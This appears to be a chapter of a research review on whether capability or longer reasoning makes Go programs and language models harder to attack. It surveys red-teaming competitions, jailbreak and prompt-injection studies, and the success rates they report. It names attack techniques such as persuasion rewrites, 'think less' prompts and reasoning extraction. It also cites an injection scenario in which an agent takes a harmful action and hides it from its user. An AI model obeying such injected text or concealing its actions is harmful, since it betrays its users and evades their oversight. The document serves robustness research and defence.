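The results for training compute are mixed. Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) say in *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, that new attacks took more compute to find than attacks on the undefended KataGo. The original adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days to train and won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits. The ninth adversary in the repeated training took 7,337 GPU-days, including the training it inherited, and won only 59% at the same setting.

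The trend is less encouraging for KataGo's own defence. The cyclic adversary that beat the December 2023 network took 4,476 days in total. The one that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 days and had a higher win rate, even though KataGo had trained for five more months. Luck and small changes in method could explain the difference, but these figures don't show attacks taking steadily longer.

Weak settings also remained easy to attack. After about 500 days of training, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% of its games at 256 visits. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to beat the undefended network.

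Besides compute, the attack required researchers to supervise the training. While learning to beat the December 2023 network, the gift adversary began dragging games out to the move limit. The training program would then score the unfinished game, which could give the adversary an unearned win. At one point 59% of games reached the limit. The adversary stopped only after the team counted these games as losses, and later as worse than ordinary losses.

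Extra search helped all the defended programs, but it was an inefficient way to make up for their mistakes. Against the strongest adversaries, each program needed more search than it needed to beat a copy of itself using 512 visits. The gift and atari adversaries were easier to overcome with search. Using tens of thousands of visits per move gives a program some protection, but a program that plays quickly gets much less.

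Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the network to resist them. But each round of training protected the network mainly against attacks it had already seen. Language-model classifiers had a similar weakness when researchers moved an attack to a new place in the text. KataGo's networks were far better than any person at ordinary Go and had seen many examples of rings, but they still didn't learn the general idea that lets an amateur handle a new ring.

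### Untested routes to a robust program

One possible solution is to train on many more attacks. Finding attacks took most of the compute, so Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to produce them. One candidate is latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's internal activity instead of searching for moves that would cause the same mistake. Another possible solution is to find training methods that help a program learn more from each example.

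Other methods would change self-play itself. Population training keeps a collection of different players instead of using copies of one. In a version called PSRO, developers repeatedly train a new player to beat a mixture of the existing ones and add it to the collection. A player that specialises in rings could then stay in the mixture even if it loses to most opponents. This directly addresses self-play's lack of variety, but developers still have to find the ring specialist, and finding attacks was the most demanding part of the nine rounds.

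DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, uses a training method that aims for play no opponent can exploit. Tseng and colleagues note that the method has scaled to Stratego, which has far more possible games than Go, and mention it as a promising option, but they didn't test it on Go.

A developer could also keep updating a program while people are attacking it. All the adversaries here trained against a frozen network, which gave them as long as they needed to find a mistake. A Go server's operator could respond to repeated losses to the same trick by retraining the program or changing how it plays. This would not protect people who download a copy, because an attacker can download the same copy and practise on it in private.

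### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has continued to improve. Its training site announced support for transformer networks in July 2026, and the main training run began using them in August. The site's strongest rated network is now a transformer.

In July 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo won a series against KataGo by two games to one. *シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜、人間の囲碁はまだ終わっていないのか* (technews, 2026), a Japanese account of the match, reports that he started each game with two extra stones on the board. It describes the deciding game as quiet, with Shin concentrating on defence and secure territory. A win with that handicap doesn't show that he is stronger than KataGo, and nothing in the account suggests that he used a ring or the gift attack.

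No one appears to have published a test of a new adversary trained against any KataGo network released after May 2024. The current networks may be much harder to beat, since they have a different design and more training. But the transformer Tseng and colleagues built shows that the new design alone does not guarantee this, and the May 2024 network lost even after more than a year of training on rings.

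## Are today's most capable language models the hardest to fool?

Nobody seems to have publicly attacked the newest Go programs, but people attack new language models as soon as companies release them, so there are plenty of results to compare. Unlike the experiments on Pythia, these comparisons cover models that people actually use, but the models differ in size, data, training and safeguards all at once. Many developers also keep model sizes secret, so researchers often compare robustness with scores on a capability benchmark instead of with size. A common choice is GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

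### Two public competitions

The largest comparison comes from Gray Swan, a company that pays members of the public to break AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a competition the company held in March and April 2025, with prizes worth $171,800. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models from eight developers. Each of the 44 scenarios had a rule that the attacker tried to make the agent break. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to get it to reveal someone else's. AI judges ruled on the attempts first, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) supplied human experts for appeals.

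More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and attackers broke every model in every scenario. Prompt injections worked 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. The team then chose 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them on 19 models. A single attack broke a model in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly every scenario.

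More capable models tended to resist these attacks slightly better, but there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini are about equally capable, yet one was much easier to attack than the other. GPT-4.5 is roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o and scores higher on benchmarks, but it wasn't correspondingly harder to attack. A model's release date was also a poor predictor of how well it resisted attacks.

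AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* plots attack success in the same competition against GPQA scores. The R² was 0.097, so a straight-line relation with GPQA accounts for only about 10% of the variation in attack success between models. AISI says it hasn't yet seen strong evidence that more capable systems resist attacks better even without extra safeguards, though it might have expected them to.

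Gray Swan has since turned the competition into a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues analysed an early round, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. All the attacks were prompt injections, and in nearly every scenario they had to make the agent both take a harmful action and hide it from its user. In most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether its final answer revealed the attack.

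The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between GPQA scores and success rates was −0.31, where −1 would mean that success rates fall in a perfectly straight line as capability rises and 0 would mean no straight-line relation. The p-value was 0.3, so if capability and robustness were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 30% of the time.

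That doesn't establish that they are unrelated, because with only 13 models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.73 to 0.29. That range includes everything from a strong benefit to a modest harm. The square of −0.31 is 0.096, almost exactly AISI's figure from the earlier competition, so two competitions with different scenarios and many different models point to the same weak tendency. This makes the tendency more believable. But models from one developer share a lot of their training, so there are fewer independent data points than models.

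Both competitions used leading models, which are all fairly capable. A benefit that is obvious over a thousandfold range of model sizes could be hard to detect over such a narrow range of capability.

Attackers broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, whereas in a competition in early 2025 every model failed in every scenario. But Opus 4.5 had an easier test, because it faced about 12,000 attempts and the attacks had to be concealed. Models in the earlier competition faced about 80,000 attempts on average, with no need for concealment. Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the later competition, so with more time attackers would probably have broken Opus 4.5 in more scenarios.

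### What else differs between the models

How hard a model is to fool seems to depend more on its developer than on its capability score. In the later competition, attacks succeeded much less often against Claude and GPT models than against most of the others. AISI concludes that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money its developer has put into building, testing and deploying them. Even among very recent releases, AISI could break some with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours.

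Differences in safety spending can hide the effect of capability on robustness. Suppose two companies each have three models, which score 70, 80 and 90 on a capability benchmark. At the company that spends heavily on safety, attacks succeed 3%, 2% and 1% of the time. At the other, they succeed 9%, 8% and 7% of the time. At both companies, the more capable models are harder to fool, but the correlation between capability and attack success across all six models is only −0.26.

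Safety spending can also create a correlation between capability and robustness when capability itself has no effect on robustness. If the richest companies build the most capable models and also spend the most on safety, their models will be both more capable and harder to fool. A developer with less money could then match their capability without gaining any robustness.

Comparing models from one developer reduces this problem. In the later competition, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and harder to attack than the older Nova 1 Premier. These results support the idea that capability makes models harder to fool, but a company may give its best model more safety training, or improve that training between releases. The Claude models' settings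 also differed, as only Haiku was allowed to reason before acting.

Comparisons between developers can also mislead when their models weren't tested on the same scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA, and Dziemian and colleagues contrast their attack success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%. But Gemini's overall rate includes scenarios where the agent operated a computer by looking at the screen, in which its rate was 16.2%. Kimi K2 wasn't tested on those because it can't read images. Without them, Gemini would still have had the highest rate, but by a much smaller margin.

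Rankings also depend on which models the attackers were targeting. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest to break in the competition, but in the replay it failed 45% of the time, compared with 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 51% for Nova 1 Premier. Opus 4.5 was still the hardest to break, at 2.5%. Timing can also affect rankings. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, which may have raised the success rate of attacks on it because attackers had already learned what worked on other models.

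### Ten models and one automated attack

An automated attack makes the comparison fairer because every model faces the same attacker. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) used one to test ten models from eight developers. An attacking model holds several conversations with the target at once, changes tactics when the target resists, and drops conversations that aren't making progress. The test used 100 harmful requests, with up to six conversations for each. In the table, success is the share of requests for which the attack worked, and the last column counts every call to the target, the attacking model and the judge.

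| Model | Parameters | Success | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 100% | 1,392 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 billion | 78% | 24,456 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 73% | 24,301 |
| MiniMax M2 | 230 billion | 55% | 13,063 |
| GLM-4.6 | 357 billion | 99% | 7,624 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 99% | 2,619 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 671 billion | 96% | 10,325 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 100% | 893 |
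| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 97% | 4,170 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 42% | 8,658 |

The attack worked in 83.9% of the 1,000 combinations of model and request. Young reports a rank correlation of −0.12 between model size and the attack's success rate (p = 0.74). A rank correlation compares only the order of the models on each measure. The attack worked on every request against both the smallest model and one of the largest. The most resistant model was the version of Kimi K2 that reasons before answering, but the attack worked almost every time against the ordinary version, which has the same number of parameters.

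Six of the ten success rates are between 96% and 100%, so the attack was too strong for its success rate to distinguish those models. The number of calls it needed distinguishes them better. The attack nearly always succeeded against both Cogito 2.1 and Mistral Large 3, which are almost the same size, but it needed more than 11 times as many calls for Cogito. The two smallest models are near opposite ends of the range, so size still predicts the number of calls poorly. The attack needed the most calls for the two GPT-OSS models, although one has more than five times as many parameters as the other. Its success rates against them, 78% and 73%, are close enough for the difference to be chance.

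The number of parameters is only a rough measure of capability, especially as most of these models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Kimi K2, for example, uses 32 billion of its trillion. Young found no relation with the number of parameters in use either. The sample also leaves out Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's main GPT models, so it can't show how the most heavily protected models would have done.

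The choice of judge is another weakness. DeepSeek V3.1 ran the attacks, judged whether they had worked, and was one of the ten targets. On a sample of 500 conversations, it agreed with a separate safety model, Llama Guard 3, 78.8% of the time. When they disagreed, DeepSeek was more than twice as likely as Llama Guard to call the response harmful, so the success rates may be somewhat too high. This bias is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 100% and 42%.

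### A newer model that was easier to persuade

If capability protected models, each new release from the same company should be harder to fool than the last. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested this in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), first on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and some months later on Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1.

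All three models faced two automated attacks on the same 7,826 harmful requests. The first is a search in which an attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, keeps the most promising and revises them based on the target's responses. The second rewrites each request once with a persuasion technique, such as an appeal to authority, without using the target's response. Five models from different companies then judged the apparent successes, and one counted only if at least four judged it harmful. Each rate in the table is a share of attempts, where an attempt is one run of one attack on one request.

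| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got any response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Search, counting only those | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only those | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 was harder to break than Opus 4.8, but the newest of the three models was the easiest. Franco didn't measure capability, so this compares the models only by release date. Even so, a customer who upgrades to a company's newer model can't assume it will be harder to fool.

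The fourth row explains part of the difference. Fable 5 often returned nothing, and an empty response can't be harmful. When Franco counted only attempts that got a response, the search worked almost as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. Among those attempts, persuasion still worked nearly 14 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, so the newest model seems to have become much easier to persuade, regardless of how often it responds.

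Some of the empty responses may come from safeguards outside the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Such safeguards could also explain why the attacks worked on 9.24% of cybersecurity attempts against Opus 4.8 but on only 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. They protect a service as well as the model's own refusals would, but they reveal little about what the model itself has learned to resist.

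The models' order of robustness changes with the subject. The attacks got Opus 4.8 to help develop software exploits in 21.9% of attempts, but never got either Fable model to do so. Fable 5.1 was the weakest on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. Fable 5, the most robust overall, was the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

The comparison has one serious flaw. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so the attacker may have improved as well as the target. But a generally stronger attacker should raise success rates on every type of request, and on child-safety requests the search succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 (5.5%) than against Fable 5 (10.2%). Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done so.

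The ranking also depends on how many of the five judges had to agree. Fable 5 was the most robust model whatever the number, but if one or two judges had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have ranked last, below Fable 5.1. The difference between the two Fable models is therefore better supported than the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's own tests offer some support. In its system card for Mythos 5.1 (the company's published account of how it tested the model), Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5.

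### What seven models cannot settle

In some small studies, larger models look harder to jailbreak. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received the same 250 prompts, split equally among plain harmful requests, role-play, hypothetical stories, fake system commands and encoded text. The rank correlation between model size and attack success was −0.64, much stronger than in the larger studies, but the p-value was 0.12.

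Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not predict robustness, but their data support neither that conclusion nor its opposite. With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An approximate confidence interval here runs from −0.94 to 0.2, so larger models could be much more robust or slightly less robust than smaller ones.

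More prompts would give a better estimate of each model's success rate, but there would still be only seven models, three of them from Meta's Llama family.

The result also depends on what counts as a success. Phi-4, one of the seven models, judged the responses, and Niloy and Rahaman had not yet properly checked its verdicts against human ones. It labelled most successes as partial, meaning that the response contained some harmful material but had heavy caveats or lacked details. If only responses that Phi-4 rated fully harmful count, the success rates fall to between 0.4% and 8.8% and the trend reverses, with a rank correlation of about +0.32 across the same seven models.

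A faulty measure can easily create a difference between models. A second judge, a simple program, counted a response as a success unless it was very short or contained a standard refusal phrase. It put the success rate at 40.8% against Llama 3.1 8B and 16.8% against the older Llama 3 8B, which would suggest that Meta's newer model was far easier to fool. With Phi-4 as the judge, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2%. At least 49 of the apparent successes against Llama 3.1 were refusals that the program missed because they contained curly apostrophes instead of straight ones.

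### Prompt injection in Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic's published prompt-injection results show large improvements in its models. The Decoder reports that in a Gray Swan test that gave attackers 15 attempts, the success rate fell from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5. The rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were 2.6% and 2.8%. These two share an underlying model, so the gap between them shows roughly how much a score can differ for reasons other than the model itself. Opus 5's lead over Mythos 5 is three times that gap, but still only 0.6 percentage points.

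Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 scenarios that tested it as a browser agent. Even if those scenarios are typical of what the agent will meet, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. A much lower rate could still cause trouble for an agent that reads thousands of web pages.

Resistance to prompt injection doesn't always come with better handling of harmful requests from users. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Opus 4.8 in long conversations on harmful topics, although Gray Swan's attacks succeeded less than half as often. Similarly, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's test but was broadly comparable to earlier models across the wider set of attacks on agents.

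A single model's results can also vary more between settings than different models' results vary within one setting. VentureBeat describes tests of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in which prompt injections failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. With additional safeguards, it was still 57.1% after 200 attempts.

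A company could therefore describe the same model as almost immune or as easy to hijack, depending on which setting it chose to test. Anthropic published both results, but it was testing its own models, and the results can't show how Claude compares with rival models that were tested differently.

### Why some robustness tests improve with capability

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about capability because "robustness" covers tests whose scores relate to capability in very different ways. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this relationship for a wide range of safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

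They first computed a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. They took the models' results on 12 benchmarks, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put them on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum captured 70.8% of the variation, so a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the rest.

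Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the score on each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores being better, so a positive correlation means that more capable models were more robust. This is the opposite of the sign convention in the comparisons above.

| Robustness test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 0.46 |
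| GCG jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Jailbreaks found by tree search | −0.43 |

The first three are older kinds of test. ANLI measures how well a model can tell whether one statement follows from another, using examples that people wrote to fool leading models of the time. AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ contain ordinary language questions altered by, for example, adding typos or replacing words. The alterations were chosen because they fooled particular earlier models. More capable models do better on all three.

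This improvement probably has little to do with resisting attackers. Scores on the ordinary questions that AdvGLUE alters had a correlation of 0.62 with capability, almost the same as scores on the altered ones. A question designed to fool an older model is just a difficult question for a newer one, because nobody has searched for the wording that would fool the newer model.

On the jailbreak tests, more capable models were somewhat less robust. But Ren and colleagues treat correlations weaker than 0.4 as low, and only the result for tree search reaches that threshold. The attacks were developed on other models and then transferred, so the scores depend partly on how similar each target was to the source. Weak models, the smallest of which had 0.5 billion parameters, may also have scored as more robust because they could not write a harmful answer even when they did not refuse.

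For image classifiers, too, whether robustness increased with capability depended on the test. Accuracy on ordinary photographs had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are difficult for classifiers. But among 63 adversarially trained classifiers, accuracy on ordinary photographs had a correlation of −0.42 with accuracy under an attack that searches for error-causing changes to each image.

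More capable models showed a weak tendency to be harder to fool in the competitions of 2025 and later, but slightly easier to fool in the jailbreak results from 2024. Developers may have put more safety work into their best models in the meantime. The two kinds of study also used different attacks, targets and judges, so the reversal isn't good evidence that the effect of capability itself has changed.

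### How much harm a successful attack does

Attack success rates count every success equally, but jailbreaking a capable model can give an attacker much more than jailbreaking a weaker one. Ren and colleagues looked at WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, where models get higher safety scores if they know less. The correlations between capability and these safety scores were −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for cybersecurity, far stronger than any of the jailbreak correlations.

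Suppose attacks work on 10% of requests to an older model and 5% of requests to a newer one, but a successful answer from the newer model is four times as useful to a criminal. The newer model is twice as hard to fool, yet the average attempt on it does twice as much harm. The factor of four is made up, and none of the studies here measures the real one. AISI notes that its figures on harmful compliance don't measure whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

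Each successful prompt injection can do more damage even while success rates fall, if people give more capable agents access to more accounts and leave them to work for longer. Someone who hijacks a chatbot may get only a bad answer, but a hijacked agent can also send money, delete files or change a company's code.

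## Does letting a model reason for longer make it harder to fool?

A reasoning model writes out its working, often called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers can usually set how much working to allow, and more working takes more inference compute. Researchers can therefore give one model more or less time to reason while keeping its size, data and safety training the same. This is a cleaner test than any comparison between companies' models. It is also cleaner than comparing the ordinary and reasoning versions of Kimi K2, which had different training. An automated attack worked on 97% of requests to the ordinary version and 42% of requests to the reasoning version.

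### How reasoning could help

A model that answers immediately has to start complying or refusing as soon as it has read the prompt. A reasoning model can first work out what the prompt asks for, where each instruction came from, and whether its rules allow the request.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o1 models. The prompt contained the problem 66 × 53 and 22 made-up exchanges in which the answer to every multiplication was 42. In its reasoning, the model identified 42 as the answer that fit the pattern. It then identified the exchanges as part of a block it had been instructed to ignore, so it multiplied the numbers and got 3,498.

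*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI also trains models to reason about written safety rules. A model first answers prompts that include the relevant rules, and its reasoning refers to them. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and trains on the same reasoning and answers, so that the model learns the rules and learns to consult them. A second stage uses reinforcement learning, with a judge that can see the rules. In ordinary safety training, a model has to infer the rules from examples, and attackers look for cases that the examples missed. A written rule might cover some of those cases.

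But a model can know its rules and still be easy to fool. Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements: the model must be able to tell instructions from data, someone must have written adequate rules, the model must know them, and it must be able to apply them to strange cases. They claim that extra reasoning helps only with the last, and compare the model to a judge who gets more time to think but has no say in what the law is.

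### OpenAI's tests on o1

The OpenAI team tested o1-preview and o1-mini without training them against the attacks or warning them beforehand. Most of the tests were deliberately artificial. The model got an addition, multiplication or competition mathematics problem, along with a block of text it was supposed to ignore. The attacker wrote that block and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer, so it was clear whether an attack had worked.

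The attacks included many-shot prompts and an attacking model that got up to 25 tries and learned from its failures. With the attacker's resources held fixed, the attacks' success rate generally fell towards zero as the target model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also helped against a white-box attack that feeds optimised numbers into the model in place of words, although a strong enough version still worked well.

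Attacks didn't always become steadily less successful as the model reasoned for longer. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, many-shot prompts failed against a model with very little time to reason, apparently because it couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions. The attack worked more often with a little more reasoning, and less often as reasoning increased further. A similar inability to follow the attacker's instructions protected GPT-3.5 Turbo from encoded requests.

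In a more realistic test, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained injected instructions to output a particular word. More reasoning cut the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. It also improved the model's accuracy on images that attackers had altered to fool Google's Bard, though nobody had adapted those images to o1.

Forty human red-teamers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level and tried them on the other four.

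| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of the 80 prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Breaking the model took an average of about 23 attempts at the highest reasoning level, roughly twice the 11 needed at the lowest. These averages are rough because each is based on only 20 successes. If attempts were independent, the standard error would be about two attempts at the lowest level and five at the highest, so levels 2 to 4 are indistinguishable. People still broke the model at every level, and a dozen more attempts is little extra work for an attacker.

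### Where more reasoning did not help

Requests for harmful information were the clearest exception. The attacking model could rephrase each request freely, and it succeeded within a few attempts no matter how long o1 reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to ambiguity than to a lack of robustness. The attacker often removed any sign of bad intent, which left a question that the rules arguably allowed o1 to answer. The judge still counted the answer as a successful attack because it was relevant to the original request.

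This explanation is plausible, and the examples given support it. It also limits what we can conclude from the arithmetic results, because real safety rules leave many cases ambiguous. Longer reasoning did make o1 safer against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, but that test didn't let attackers respond to a refusal by looking for a loophole.

The team also found two problems specific to reasoning models. One is a "think less" attack, which gets the model to cut its reasoning short. It worked well on o1-mini and much less well on o1-preview. A company can at least watch for this attack by looking for answers that took unusually little computation.

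They call the other problem "nerd sniping", in which a model gets stuck in long, unproductive reasoning. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in a typical case. A long chain of thought therefore isn't a sign that the model has dealt with an attack safely. The extra reasoning may not have caused the failures, though, since a confusing attack could both lengthen the reasoning and be more likely to succeed.

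### When attackers can see the reasoning

OpenAI's results are based only on the model's final answer. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when attackers can also read the model's reasoning, as they can with open models. They tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. To control the length of the reasoning, they cut it off at a set number of tokens, or prompted the model to continue if it stopped early.

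The results resembled OpenAI's when only final answers were judged. As the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and its success rate at protecting a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusal rates for harmful requests barely changed, and Qwen3-8B's stayed at around 70%.

The trend reversed when they judged the models' reasoning instead. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% over the same range, and robustness to secret extraction fell by roughly 60%. Across the models, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

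Small risks add up as a model reasons for longer, as they do over repeated attempts. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing something that should stay hidden, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a secret or dangerous instructions succeeds as soon as the model writes them anywhere the attacker can read. But someone who plants an instruction in a document usually wants the model to act on it, and gains nothing if the model only considers it in its reasoning. Wu and colleagues accept this. The fall from 90% to below 20% is therefore the least worrying of their results, although it is the most dramatic.

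Visible reasoning can also help an attacker improve the next attempt. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested four Gemini models on 100 scenarios, with up to 150 attempts at each, and counted an attack as successful only if the model took the action the attacker wanted. Showing the attacker the reasoning reduced the share of scenarios that Gemini 4 Argon withstood from 100% to 92%, and the share for Gemini 3.8 Flash from 73% to 61%. The shares for the other two models each fell by two percentage points. These drops are much smaller than the one in Wu's measure of the working.

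Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't remove every risk, because some models can use tools while they reason. A bad step may then send an email or run a program before there is a final answer to check. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call outside services during their reasoning. The share of cases in which Phi-4-reasoning made no unsafe call fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. These models had no real tools, so the result suggests a risk but doesn't measure how deployed agents behave. Attackers can also sometimes extract hidden reasoning. In a Gray Swan competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal theirs at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

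Some attacks exploit the reasoning itself. Fortune (2025) reports that in tests, one such attack succeeded 27% of the time with minimal reasoning, 51% at natural reasoning lengths, and at least 80% with extended reasoning.

### Attackers who adapt

The fairest test gives a model more time to reason and lets the attacker adapt to it. Anthropic came close to this test in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. The table shows how often adaptive prompt-injection attacks succeeded without additional safeguards. It gives the share of attackers' goals achieved within 200 attempts for coding and computer use, and the share of 389 scenarios broken within ten attempts for web browsing.

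| Setting | Model | Standard thinking | Extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 70.0% |
| Coding | Opus 4.5 | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.5 | 85.7% | 78.6% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 85.7% | 78.6% |
| Browsing | Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4% | 54.2% |
| Browsing | Opus 4.5 | 16.2% | 18.8% |
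| Browsing | Opus 4.6 | 2.8% | 2.1% |

Extended thinking helped in coding, made little difference in computer use, and seems to have slightly hurt two of the three models in browsing. The computer-use figures are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were only 14 goals and that attackers achieved one fewer against each Opus model when it used extended thinking. For single attempts in computer use, extended thinking made Sonnet 4.5 much easier to fool, raising the attack success rate from 19.0% to 41.8%. Anthropic says extended thinking further improves Opus 4.6's robustness in computer use. The figures support this, but the gain is small.

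More reasoning also helped an OpenAI model only slightly. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against GPT-5.6-Terra and tested the model at three levels of reasoning effort on 560 prompt-injection cases. From low to high effort, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 19.4% to 17.6%, and the share of cases broken within ten attempts fell from 48.4% to 43.6%. On one of the three groups of tasks, attempts succeeded slightly more often at high effort than at low.

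This small gain may overstate the benefit of longer reasoning, because the attacker had trained against medium effort and Yin and colleagues didn't retrain it for the other levels. But low effort still includes some reasoning, so the test may miss a larger difference between some reasoning and none. The choice of model mattered far more than the effort level. The same attacker succeeded in 93.8% of cases within ten attempts against GPT-5.6-Luna, a less robust model in the same family.

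A high reasoning setting is not enough by itself to make a model hard to fool. Kurakin and colleagues used one for every model they tested. With up to 320 attempts per scenario, Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker broke itself in 34% of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90%, and three leading open models in 99%. The study did not compare these results with lower reasoning settings, so they can't show how much the reasoning helped. They do show that attackers benefit from better models too. Within 150 attempts, Argon broke itself in 13% of scenarios, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did not break Argon in any.

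In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models at high reasoning levels and found that GPT-5.6 resisted direct prompt injections much better than GPT-5.1. They credit training against an automated attacker. GPT-5.6 was also more capable, but the amount of reasoning allowed can't explain much of the difference.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the benefit varies so much because extra inference compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, reasoning added more robustness to models that were already fairly robust, and differences in model size didn't explain this. If this explanation is right, longer reasoning can't replace defensive training, but the training should make the reasoning more useful.

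### Reasoning compared with search in Go

The closest parallel to longer reasoning in Go is KataGo's search. More visits made the program harder to beat, but Tseng and colleagues found that at 65,536 visits the strongest adversaries still won 56% of games against one defended network and 42% against another. Similarly, longer reasoning in language models reduces the success of many attacks but has almost no effect on others.

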